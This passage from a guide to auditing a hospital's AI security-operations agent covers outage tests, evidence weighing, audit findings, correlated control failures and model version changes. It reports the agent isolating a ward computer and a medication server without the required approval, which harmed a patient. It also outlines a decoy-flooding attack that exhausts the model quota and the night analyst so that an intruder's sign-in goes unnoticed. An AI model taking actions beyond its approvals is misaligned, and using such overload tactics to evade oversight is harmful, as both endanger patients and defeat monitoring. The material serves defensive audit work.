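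3. Engineers send in numbered test alerts at the normal rate of about 42 an hour, including some from staged attacks.
4. They cut one dependency for three hours.
5. The auditor records which alerts close, which commands run, which substitute takes over, and who gets an alarm and when.
6. During the cut, engineers change some facts. They assign a laptop to a ward, for example, and an analyst withdraws an approval.
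7. They restore the dependency and check every numbered alert and command.
8. They repeat the test for the other four, then cut all five together.

A complete loss of connection is the easiest failure to detect, so engineers also simulate slow responses, scores of zero, and errors indicating that the model no longer exists. The test should also include partial failures. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) recorded an average error rate of 1.4% over four and a half hours on 16 July 2026, with a peak of about 31%. A switch that activates only after five minutes of complete failure would not have activated during this incident.

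| Dependency cut | Answers that fail |
|---|---|
| Telemetry | Nobody gets an alarm within the time limit; or the system closes an alert after searching only old records |
| Model | An alert closes without a valid verdict; or the substitute does something that its class forbids |
| Identity service | No analyst can sign in to release a computer; or someone uses an emergency account without setting off an alarm |
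| Approval channel | A waiting action runs without an answer; or nobody contacts the analyst another way |
| Action channel | The screen shows a connected computer as isolated; or an expired command runs after the channel returns |
| All five | Staff can't carry out the written procedure with what they still have |

After the network is restored, the auditor checks the number on each alert as well as the total. Engineers sent 125 alerts during Eastmere's three-hour cut and the SIEM later held 125, but four numbers were missing and four others appeared twice. The agent treated each duplicate as a new alert, and in one case it isolated a spare laptop again after an analyst had released it. Giving each command a unique number, and refusing any command whose number has already been used, would prevent this.

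The telemetry cut should also last longer than Eastmere can store its logs. The program that forwards logs from Eastmere's servers can hold two gigabytes when it can't reach the SIEM. The servers write half a gigabyte an hour, so after four hours the program runs out of space and starts overwriting the oldest lines. In a six-hour outage, Eastmere would lose the records of the first two hours, which might include the moment an intruder got in.

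A test segment can miss a dependency that exists only in the live system. Eastmere can reduce this gap by cutting off the live model for 15 minutes on a quiet afternoon, with extra analysts on duty and all automatic actions switched off. For the other dependencies, the night staff can walk through the procedure without disconnecting anything. When they try this for the identity service, they find that they couldn't open the procedure during an outage, because it is on a shared drive that requires them to sign in.

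## Weighing the evidence and writing the findings

Eastmere's supplier states in writing that the agent isolates a ward computer only after a person approves. When an administrator sent the isolation command from the agent's account to a spare computer with a ward machine's settings, the computer went offline and nobody was asked to approve it. The auditor believes the test over the statement. Most conflicts in the evidence are harder to settle, and she needs to give reasons for her decisions that Eastmere's managers and the supplier can check.

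### Six kinds of evidence

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes standards for auditors of US government programmes. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. It doesn't bind Eastmere's auditor, but its reasoning also applies to a hospital. According to GAO's *Requirements*, evidence that auditors observe or examine directly is generally more reliable than evidence they get indirectly. GAO also prefers original documents to copies, and evidence from a knowledgeable, unbiased third party to evidence from the management under audit.

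On that basis, this table runs roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor statement | What the supplier claims | Whether the claim is true at Eastmere |
| Third-party certificate | That an outside body checked the supplier against a named standard | Anything outside the standard or the certificate's scope |
| Policy document | What Eastmere decided should happen | Whether it happens |
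| Exported configuration | What the settings allowed on the day of the export | Whether the software obeys them, and what changed the next day |
| Log sample | What happened over weeks or months | Events that the log doesn't record |
| Observed test | What the system did under the test's conditions | What it does under other conditions |

Which evidence is stronger depends on the question. An observed test covers one night, so a log is better evidence of what the agent did over the past 90 days. Only a policy or a committee's minutes can show that someone with authority agreed to a permission. GAO warns that its comparisons aren't enough by themselves to judge evidence, and says that a large volume of evidence doesn't make up for poor quality. Forty policy documents therefore wouldn't outweigh the test in which the spare computer went offline.

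As in penetration testing, a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If the spare computer had stayed online, the auditor would have learned only that this command didn't work that day.

Logs also need to be tested, because they can omit actions. In *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, Asböck (2026) blocked several AI agents in Microsoft's administration tools and then searched the audit log for those actions. The log contained the block on his own agent and the setting that disabled other companies' agents, but nothing about Microsoft's prebuilt agents, which he had also blocked. This is one practitioner's test, and Microsoft may have since closed the gap. The auditor can use the same method by having an administrator carry out ten known actions and then checking whether all ten appear in the log.

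### What a certificate leaves untested

Eastmere's supplier is certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the usual standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. ISO, which publishes both, lists risk assessment, accountability, data protection and continual improvement among the components of the AI standard.

Both standards concern how an organisation manages its work. ISO QSL (2026), a certification body, says that ISO 42001 "isn't a standard for AI tools". According to iTeh's summary of the rules for certifiers, certification covers the management system. BSI (2025), another certifier, offers technical assessment of AI products as a separate service.

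A certificate may also cover only one department of the company, as AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains. The auditor therefore asks for the scope statement and checks that it includes the team that runs the hosted model.

Customers can learn little about an AI product's performance from a certificate. For example, in its description of Security Copilot, its AI product for SOCs, Microsoft says the ISO 42001 certification confirms that an independent third party reviewed how the company manages AI risks. Microsoft also reports "consistent or improved performance" in evaluations, but gives no error rates or exact model version. It leaves customers responsible for reviewing outputs and validating decisions.

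The certificates are still reasonable evidence that the supplier has a process for assessing risks and somebody responsible for it, which Eastmere could hardly check for itself. They don't show how many attacks the system closes at Eastmere, whether a cover story fools it, whether the approval gate can be bypassed, or what happens when the link fails.

### The records behind one decision

At 03:20 an analyst approved the agent's request to disable a ward nurse's account. Suppose the request was wrong. The identity service's log entry gives the time, the nurse's username and the analyst's name. An investigator who reads only that entry will conclude that the analyst made a bad decision, and will probably send her for training.

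In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, Zeltser describes this as a general problem. The AI recommends an action, the employee carries it out, and the log records it as an ordinary human decision. He cites a list of risks in which OWASP, a software security organisation, describes the agent in such cases as an untraceable influence.

To find out what happened, the investigator needs eight records.

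| Record | What it contains | What it might reveal about the nurse's account |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The complete text sent to the model | The lookup service had put the nurse's address in the wrong country |
| Model version | The exact identifier of the model that answered | A substitute model answered |
| Instructions | The standing instructions and tool descriptions in force | An engineer had changed them that afternoon |
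| Output | The full recommendation and stated confidence | The summary left out a month of sign-ins from the same address |
| Policy decision | The class of the action and the rule applied | The policy correctly asked for approval |
| Approver | Who decided, when she opened the request, and what evidence she viewed | She decided in eleven seconds, without the log lines |
| Action | The command, its target and the account that sent it | The command reached the right account |
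| Result | Whether it worked, who reversed it, and whether the target was legitimate | The nurse was locked out for 50 minutes |

Training the analyst would not fix the causes here, which were a bad country lookup, a misleading summary and a phone that couldn't show the evidence.

The records may be spread across different places. For Security Copilot, Microsoft keeps administrative events and activity data in one audit log and makes prompts and responses available through a separate tool. For its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft acknowledges that the table security teams search shows the user, time and application but not the prompt or response. Other Copilot records include the model's name, version and provider. Microsoft logs interactions with other companies' AI applications only if the customer turns on a paid feature, and it keeps those records for 180 days.

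Eastmere should give every decision a number and store all eight records under that number, where the agent can't edit them. It should keep the original output because it can't rely on rerunning the input later. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, so customers can no longer rerun an October alert on it.

The auditor tests the records by choosing ten closures and ten containments from the past 90 days and giving Eastmere one working day to reconstruct these 20 decisions. Eastmere fails if it can't produce all eight records for every decision.

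### Two findings

An audit finding usually has five parts: the criterion, condition, cause, effect and recommendation. GAO defines the condition as what the auditor found, the cause as the reason it differs from the criterion, and the effect as the result of that difference. The recommendation should follow from the cause. "An engineer made a mistake" is a poor cause because it leads only to the recommendation that engineers be more careful.

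The auditor and Eastmere's management agreed on a severity scale before the tests. A finding is critical if the system could now seriously harm a patient or hide an attack, with no other control to stop it. It is high if something else would have to fail first, medium if it makes errors harder to detect or correct, and low if it has little effect on either.

**Finding 1: The agent can isolate any computer without approval**

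| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition | An administrator used the agent's account to isolate a spare computer with a ward machine's settings. It went offline without an approval request. Permissions exported the same day let the account isolate all 6,000 computers. |
| Criterion | Eastmere's policy says that the system isolates no clinical computer until an on-duty analyst has approved that action on that computer. |
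| Cause | Engineers added the agent's account to the analysts' group so that it could read EDR records. Nobody compares the agent's permissions with those that the security committee approved. |
| Effect | The agent isolated the medication server one Thursday at 03:11. The wards lost their medication records for 90 minutes, and one patient received a painkiller twice. The same permission could disconnect all four hospitals. |
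| Recommendation | Remove the account from the group today and give the agent its own account, with read access only. Place isolation behind the approval gate, using credentials that the agent can't reach. Compare permissions with approvals every week. |
| Severity | Critical. The fault has already affected a patient's treatment, and no other control would stop the next command. |

**Finding 2: Eastmere can't establish the agent's part in past decisions**

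| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition | Eastmere produced complete records for 6 of 20 decisions. For disabled accounts, the log named an analyst or a shared service account, and never linked the action to the agent's recommendation. |
| Criterion | Eastmere's incident procedure requires investigators to establish who or what started each containment action, and why. |
| Cause | The supplier deletes recommendations after 30 days and Eastmere doesn't copy them. The agent also shares its account with the password page. |
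| Effect | Eastmere blamed an analyst for locking out a nurse when the agent's summary was misleading. It can't reliably count wrongful containments or recognise a manipulated recommendation afterwards. |
| Recommendation | Store the eight records for every decision for at least a year. Test the store each month by reconstructing five decisions. |
| Severity | Medium. Missing records don't disconnect a computer or admit an intruder, but they let both kinds of error continue for longer. |

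Eastmere's managers ask for a lower rating on the first finding because the agent has isolated only one clinical machine in a year. The auditor keeps the rating at critical because a bad update or stolen credentials could lead to misuse of the agent's permission to isolate these machines at any time. The managers may have a better case for a lower rating on the second finding if they can show that the supplier still holds the missing recommendations.

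### Four controls that fail together

Suppose Eastmere fixes both problems and every control then passes its own test. Suppose also that an attacker has the pharmacist's password and plans to use it at night.

At 02:00 the attacker starts sending files that look like malware, each slightly different, and sets off 200 severe alerts in 20 minutes. These and Eastmere's ordinary alerts use up the hour's allowance of 100 model requests by about 02:09, which cuts off the hosted model. Five minutes later Eastmere switches to its smaller local model, which may not close alerts.

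At 02:15 the attacker signs in from a laptop whose name resembles those of the pharmacy's loan machines. The local model relies on the name, describes the sign-in as routine and ranks it low. The one analyst handling alerts would need 33 hours to work through the decoys. At 02:20 the attacker sets up a rule that forwards the pharmacist's email to himself.

| Control | Why it passed its own test | Why it failed that night |
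|---|---|---|
| Resistance to manipulation | The hosted model withstood all 60 attacks (see "Testing resistance to manipulation") | The local model answered, and nobody had tested it |
| Human review | Analysts refused all 40 planted errors (see "Checking that human approval works in practice") | The coordinator paused that test whenever more than three real requests were waiting, so it never covered an overloaded analyst |
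| Fallback | No alert closed without a valid verdict (see "What happens when the network or the model is lost") | The sign-in stayed open, but nobody reached it |
| Reopening a closed alert after risky activity | It reopened the test alert within a minute | The alert had never closed, so the rule had nothing to reopen |

None of the four broke. Each worked as its engineers intended, under conditions that its own test didn't include.

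Multiplying the controls' separate failure rates would badly underestimate the risk that all four miss the same attack. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, all four would miss the same attack once in 10,000. But if 1% of attacks come during an overload in which each control misses 90%, all four miss 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%, of those attacks. That is about one in every 150 attacks overall, even though each control can still have an overall miss rate of about 10%. An attacker who can cause the overload would get past all four controls about 66% of the time.

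Eastmere can't test every combination, so the auditor looks for resources that several controls share, in this case the night analyst's time and the allowance of model requests. She then stages the whole attack on the test segment, with off-duty analysts working a simulated night shift. The exercise fails if nobody opens the sign-in alert within 30 minutes.

Eastmere could reserve part of the allowance for sign-in alerts and group the decoys by sender. It could also make the reopening rule raise the priority of alerts that are still open. After these changes, the auditor repeats the exercise with a different attack.

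### When the supplier refuses access

The supplier may refuse to provide a copy for testing, perhaps to protect its trade secrets or its other customers. The auditor starts by checking Eastmere's rights under the contract. Useful rights include testing a copy, receiving full evaluation results, keeping decision records, and getting notice of changes to the model or its filters. If Eastmere has none of these, renewing the contract is its best chance to get them.

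Meanwhile, Eastmere can test the system from outside by feeding it staged attacks through dummy accounts and recording which alerts the system closes, while Eastmere's own deterministic policy blocks every action. This can show that a cover story works, but not which filter missed it. Eastmere needs the supplier's written permission, because sending hostile text to a hosted model may break the supplier's terms or trigger a suspension.

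If important evidence is still missing, GAO suggests looking for corroboration elsewhere, narrowing the audit's scope, describing the limitation in the report, or reporting it as a finding. An older edition of the US standards, GAO's *Chapter 1*, treats restricted access to records or people as a scope limitation that can change the auditor's statement of compliance. A reader could easily assume that the system passed a test the report doesn't mention, so Eastmere's auditor might write: "The supplier did not permit a manipulation test, so this audit reaches no conclusion on whether an outsider can steer the hosted model."

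Eastmere can also limit the system to the tasks that the evidence supports. If nobody can test the model's resistance to manipulation, it could still summarise and rank alerts while fixed rules decide which ones to close. Those rules would have to close most alerts for the night analyst to keep up, which may be impossible without missing more attacks. Managers may instead accept the risk of letting the untested model close alerts. The auditor records who accepted the risk, for how long, and what they knew.

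### How a hosted model can change without Eastmere acting

A model name in Eastmere's settings may point to different models over time. Google Cloud offers Gemini aliases that automatically switch to the latest stable version. Some of Anthropic's older aliases also pointed to the newest dated version, but since the 4.6 generation each model ID refers to one fixed model, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*.

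A model's behaviour can change even when its ID stays the same. Anthropic promises not to change the model's weights, the numbers set in training, but it may change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model. It says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, but a new safety filter can matter a lot in a SOC, as the return of Fable 5 showed.

Cloud platforms can also upgrade a model automatically. Microsoft offers three settings: upgrade when a new default appears, upgrade when the current version expires, or never upgrade automatically. With the last setting, the deployment stops working when Microsoft retires the model. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and moved customers' standard deployments to GPT-5.1, so a customer's model could have changed overnight without the customer doing anything.

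| Provider | Minimum notice before it retires a model | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Model deprecations* | 60 days for public models | Some partner clouds set their own dates |
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 months for specialised variants | Previews may get only 2 weeks; safety or compliance concerns can shorten any period |
| Microsoft | 60 days for general models, 30 days for previews | Emergency retirement for security or compliance problems |

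These promises apply to planned retirements. Fable 5's customers had no comparable warning in June 2026. Sixty days is also a short time for retesting. If a new model writes more persuasive recommendations, Eastmere has to repeat the seeded-error test, which alone takes about 40 days.

If Eastmere bought a finished product, it may not control which version of the model it uses. Databricks, which resells access to other companies' models, may temporarily redirect requests to a similar version when a provider retires a model early. In July 2026, Microsoft planned to enable models run by OpenAI in Microsoft 365 Copilot after 15 days unless administrators opted out (Microsoft, *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, 2026).

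Microsoft's advice on retesting differs between its products. In the company post *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, tannerbriggs (2025) advises customers against a new risk assessment after a model update, because data handling and compliance settings stay the same. For customers who run models on its cloud platform, Microsoft recommends manual upgrades "with explicit certification" in high-risk or regulated uses. The cloud platform advice is better for Eastmere, because its main worry is that a new model will close different alerts. Tannerbriggs also says that Microsoft can provide documentation if a customer's own policy requires a review, so Eastmere has a practical reason to put that requirement in its written policy.

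### When to audit again

Eastmere should repeat the tests that a change could affect, before the change reaches the live system.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model version or supplier filter | The replay of past attacks and the manipulation test, including for any substitute model |
| Changed instructions | The same replay, and the manipulation attempts that came closest to succeeding |
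| A new tool or permission | The authority register, the gate tests and a rollback drill for the new action |
| A new data source | The input list, the tracer-word test and manipulation attempts through the new fields |

An urgent change may have to go live before testing is complete, for example because a provider has withdrawn a model. Until the tests are finished, the system should only summarise and rank alerts.

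Eastmere compares its settings and permissions each day with the last approved versions to catch unannounced changes. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by access key and model, which can reveal a program still calling an unapproved version. Eastmere also sends the same 100 test alerts to the system every night and counts how many verdicts differ from the approved ones. If 10% differ on an ordinary night, as in Canale's comparison, 20 or more would differ by chance only about once in 500 nights. This check would catch a large change in behaviour but could easily miss a new filter that affects only one rare kind of attack.
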